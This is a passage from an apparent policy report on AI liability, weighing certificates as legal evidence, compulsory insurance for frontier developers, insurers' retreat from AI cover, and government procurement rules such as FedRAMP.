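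Connecticut's pilot, which starts in July 2027, also treats a certificate as evidence, but with more conditions. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the April bill, a court may consider the certificate only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the certifier checked for that kind of harm. A developer that was reckless, misled the certifier or failed to make a repair the certifier required can't use the certificate, and no developer can use it against the state's attorney general. The General Assembly reports that a later bill replaced this clause with "substantially similar provisions".

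The condition about repairs is particularly useful because it gives a developer a financial reason to fix what the certifier finds. But CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) objects that the pilot offers no true safe harbour and doubts that it is worth the cost to participating companies. CBIA, Connecticut's main business lobby, would naturally want more protection, but its doubt is reasonable because the scheme is voluntary.

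A presumption can also give developers nearly full protection. Under a bill before Ohio's legislature, a claimant could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had intentionally done wrong, misled the certifier or concealed a danger, so a certified developer that was merely careless would usually win. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, calls this bill the model for a mature law. Fathom, which campaigns for such laws, sponsored the research.

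### Does legal protection make developers careless?

The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that legal protection for certified developers would remove the incentive it was supposed to create, because they would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Companies using their systems might also avoid looking for dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

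We can test this with the biology filter. Suppose the certificate requires the filter but not a second safeguard, which the developer could add to halve the remaining risk to 0.5 per cent a year. The table shows how much each step would save in damages, including the insurer's share. The victims' chances of winning are invented.

| Effect of the certificate | Victims' chance of winning | Yearly saving from getting certified | Yearly saving from the second safeguard |
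|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Evidence | 40% | $6 million | $2 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20% | $8 million | $1 million |
| Full protection | 0% | $10 million | Nothing |

Stronger liability protection makes the developer more eager to get certified but less willing to add safeguards beyond those certification requires. If the second safeguard cost $1.5 million a year, the developer would add it if the certificate were only evidence, but not if it created a presumption or gave full protection. In those last two cases, the public would lose a safeguard that prevents $5 million of expected harm a year.

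The committee was therefore right about precautions that go beyond the standard, but protection can still improve safety if the standard is demanding and certifiers keep it current. AI standards are unlikely to be that good for some time. Full protection also leaves victims uncompensated for harms the standard doesn't prevent, whereas some could still receive compensation under a presumption.

Ball's proposal is narrower than the first version of SB 813, because it would protect developers only when customers misuse their models. This protection is harder to defend for misuse involving biological weapons, which the filter exists to prevent, than for misuse the developer could hardly have prevented.

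For now, treating a certificate as evidence seems the best of these choices. It rewards certification a little without removing developers' reason to take further care. A state that wants more developers to get certified can use other means, such as its own purchasing, that don't limit what victims can claim.

### Insurers in place of auditors

A LawAI essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, rather than rely on auditors that the developers choose and pay. An insurer that misjudges a dangerous model has to pay the claims, whereas an auditor that passes one may lose some of its reputation. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money by being lenient.

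Weil takes the idea from older industries. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester founded in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product such as a kettle are mostly the people it might hurt. An AI developer's customers have less reason to care if its agent attacks a company that never bought it.

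Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole developer. A major change, such as a new frontier model or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. An insurer could charge more when a model was hard to evaluate, or refuse cover until the developer fixed a fault. It would have to disclose its risk assessments and could be sued for false ones.

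Compulsory insurance doesn't work well alongside legal protection for developers. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. If certified developers can't be sued, their insurers have no claims to pay and no reason to inspect them.

Weil expects insurers to manage without historical data by charging more when they are unsure, as they did with the first satellites. Catastrophes are a harder problem because an insurer that covers up to $500 million loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and wants public oversight of those risks to continue.

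Weil hopes that precautions against ordinary losses will also help to prevent catastrophes. Security against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents could plausibly do both. The biology filter is a less convincing example, because it does nothing to prevent copyright claims or bad advice from a chatbot. An insurer with limited money for inspections would probably look first at problems that produce the most claims.

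The law could also make every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators already have a similar duty under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers would then watch one another, share safety techniques and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Shared liability would also give a careful developer a reason to pay for research that its rivals could use. But even together, the developers couldn't pay for the damage from another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

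### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make a company more careless because somebody else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough good to outweigh this problem.

Trout's answer depends on whether companies would have taken too little care without insurance, and on whether the insurer can then change their behaviour. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care because they race for customers, can't keep all the benefit of their safety research, and tend to be young companies with overconfident founders. Similarly, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects neighbours who pay nothing for it, but a company that insures the whole street gains from every house that doesn't burn.

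Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophic accidents, with one specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, a non-profit owned by its policyholders. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it is not independent enough to act as a check.

Weil and Trout disagree about where insurance is most useful. Weil trusts insurers mainly with losses they can afford to pay, while Trout thinks rare, severe losses give insurers the strongest reason to study a risk and inspect their clients.

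The evidence for Trout's view comes largely from nuclear power. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. That was roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. This suggests that insurers can price a new and rare danger well. But the accidents they priced were much smaller than the worst imagined for AI, and reactors changed slowly. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the research came before the job and AIUC didn't fund it.

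### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups applied in 2026 to exclude AI from some business policies, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover because somebody wrongly accused it of using AI. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

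Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI will not necessarily do so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that the worries are exaggerated, because insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and a specialised market is likely to grow.

Frontier developers have the largest gap between their insurance cover and their potential liabilities. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. CSIS attributes the shortage of cover partly to the risk that one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their clients not making claims at the same time.

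A developer that can't buy insurance can't earn a lower premium by being safer, so P disappears from the adoption condition. If it can afford to pay damages itself, D rises instead, and it may become more careful. A small company might go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard contract limits what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. If a hospital paid $200,000 a year and lost $5 million because of a faulty model, it would usually bear $4.8 million of the loss itself. The hospital then has a strong reason to want a safer model, but the developer has less reason to build one.

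### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurance against hacking grew from small, narrow policies in the late 1990s into a profitable business worth billions of dollars a year, but it was much less successful at making companies secure. According to CSIS, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and didn't enforce their requirements consistently. By reimbursing companies for ransoms, insurers may even have helped finance the criminals.

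Some insurers also had lawyers stop investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report could help someone sue the company. Trout acknowledges that this reduced the risk of liability but increased the risk of harm.

Many cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and insurers broadly agree on requiring some basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can learn to oversee a fast-changing technology. But the change took about 20 years, and in the meantime insurers could make a profit by basing premiums on a client's size and industry. An AI insurer that did the same would charge a developer the same premium whether or not it used the biology filter.

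Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, so that insurers can learn which systems cause losses. CSIS recommends voluntary reporting of routine incidents and compulsory reporting of severe ones. Incident reporting would be useful even without compulsory insurance, since certifiers need the same information.

### Private schemes that combine an audit with insurance

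AIUC insures AI agents only if they meet its own standard, AIUC-1. Outside evaluators test the agents every quarter, and CSIS reports that AIUC will cover a client for up to $50 million. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

This arrangement improves on an ordinary certificate because a weak standard should cost the policy's backers money. Quarterly tests also suit AI better than the yearly inspections common for management certificates. But AIUC both writes the standard and sells the cover, and a growing insurer may accept bad risks for a while to win business. There has been little time for claims to show whether agents certified under AIUC-1 cause less harm than others.

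Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold a simpler product since 2018. It agrees with a client on how accurate an AI system should be, and pays if the system does worse. This works well when both sides can count the errors, as with software that screens mortgage applications, but it would be little use for the bioweapons claim.

These policies are also small. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million. Coverage of that size might reward a company for making a customer service agent more reliable, but it is far smaller than the harm a frontier model could do. A July 2026 report by authors from AIUC, other insurance companies, AI developers and the RAND Corporation outlined a larger system for catastrophes, in which private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses and an industry fund would provide tens of billions more. CSIS would have the government cover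 losses above that. Taxpayers' money should come last, because a developer that expects a bailout has less reason to prevent a disaster.

### Requiring certification from government suppliers

A government can increase S, the profit from extra sales, by buying only certified products. The best-known American example is FedRAMP, a federal programme that began in 2011 to check the security of cloud services, which store data or run software on a supplier's computers. A supplier usually hires an accredited private assessor to test the service against NIST-based security requirements. A federal agency then decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the assessment.

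FedRAMP has given cloud companies a strong reason to meet a common standard, but it has been slow and expensive. Authorisation has often taken more than a year. Suppliers and agencies gave the GAO, Congress's audit office, cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A small company that expects $500,000 of profit from government sales won't spend $1 million on an assessment, so the government may end up with fewer and larger suppliers. In 2025 the programme started a faster route that relies more on automated checks.

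Agencies have also ignored the requirement when it was inconvenient, and a purchasing rule rewards safer suppliers only if officials refuse to buy from the others. In 2019 the GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP, and one of them was using 90 cloud services that the programme hadn't authorised.

FedRAMP's security record is mixed. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department through Microsoft's online email service, which had FedRAMP authorisation. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack, and recommended that FedRAMP hold special reviews after serious incidents. The attack shows that a government needs a way to reopen a supplier's authorisation when something goes wrong. Nobody knows how many other attacks FedRAMP's requirements have prevented, so this one doesn't show that the programme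 is useless.

AI has no close equivalent yet. FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chat services in August 2025, but it examines whether a service protects the government's data, and a chatbot could pass even if it gives dangerous biology advice. A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to begin testing "high-impact" AI before using it. The agencies are responsible for that testing, and the memorandum doesn't require them to buy only systems certified by an outside body.

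States have also moved cautiously. According to the Connecticut General Assembly, the April version of the state's bill would let state agencies buy AI only if its use met state standards. Agencies would also have to publish an assessment of a system's likely effects at least 60 days before using the system. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped state agencies from signing AI contracts until the state had written a purchasing standard. He said parts of the bill would cause delays and raise the cost of important projects.

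A government could avoid some of those delays by starting with its riskiest purchases, such as AI that decides on benefits or controls critical equipment, and by paying for small suppliers' first assessments. It should also announce the requirement's start date well in advance, so that suppliers have time to adopt the techniques they need in order to pass.

Purchasing rules have less influence over models that developers use only internally, because nobody buys them. A government could refuse to buy from a developer unless its certificate also covered those models, but a developer with plenty of private customers might give up the government's business instead.
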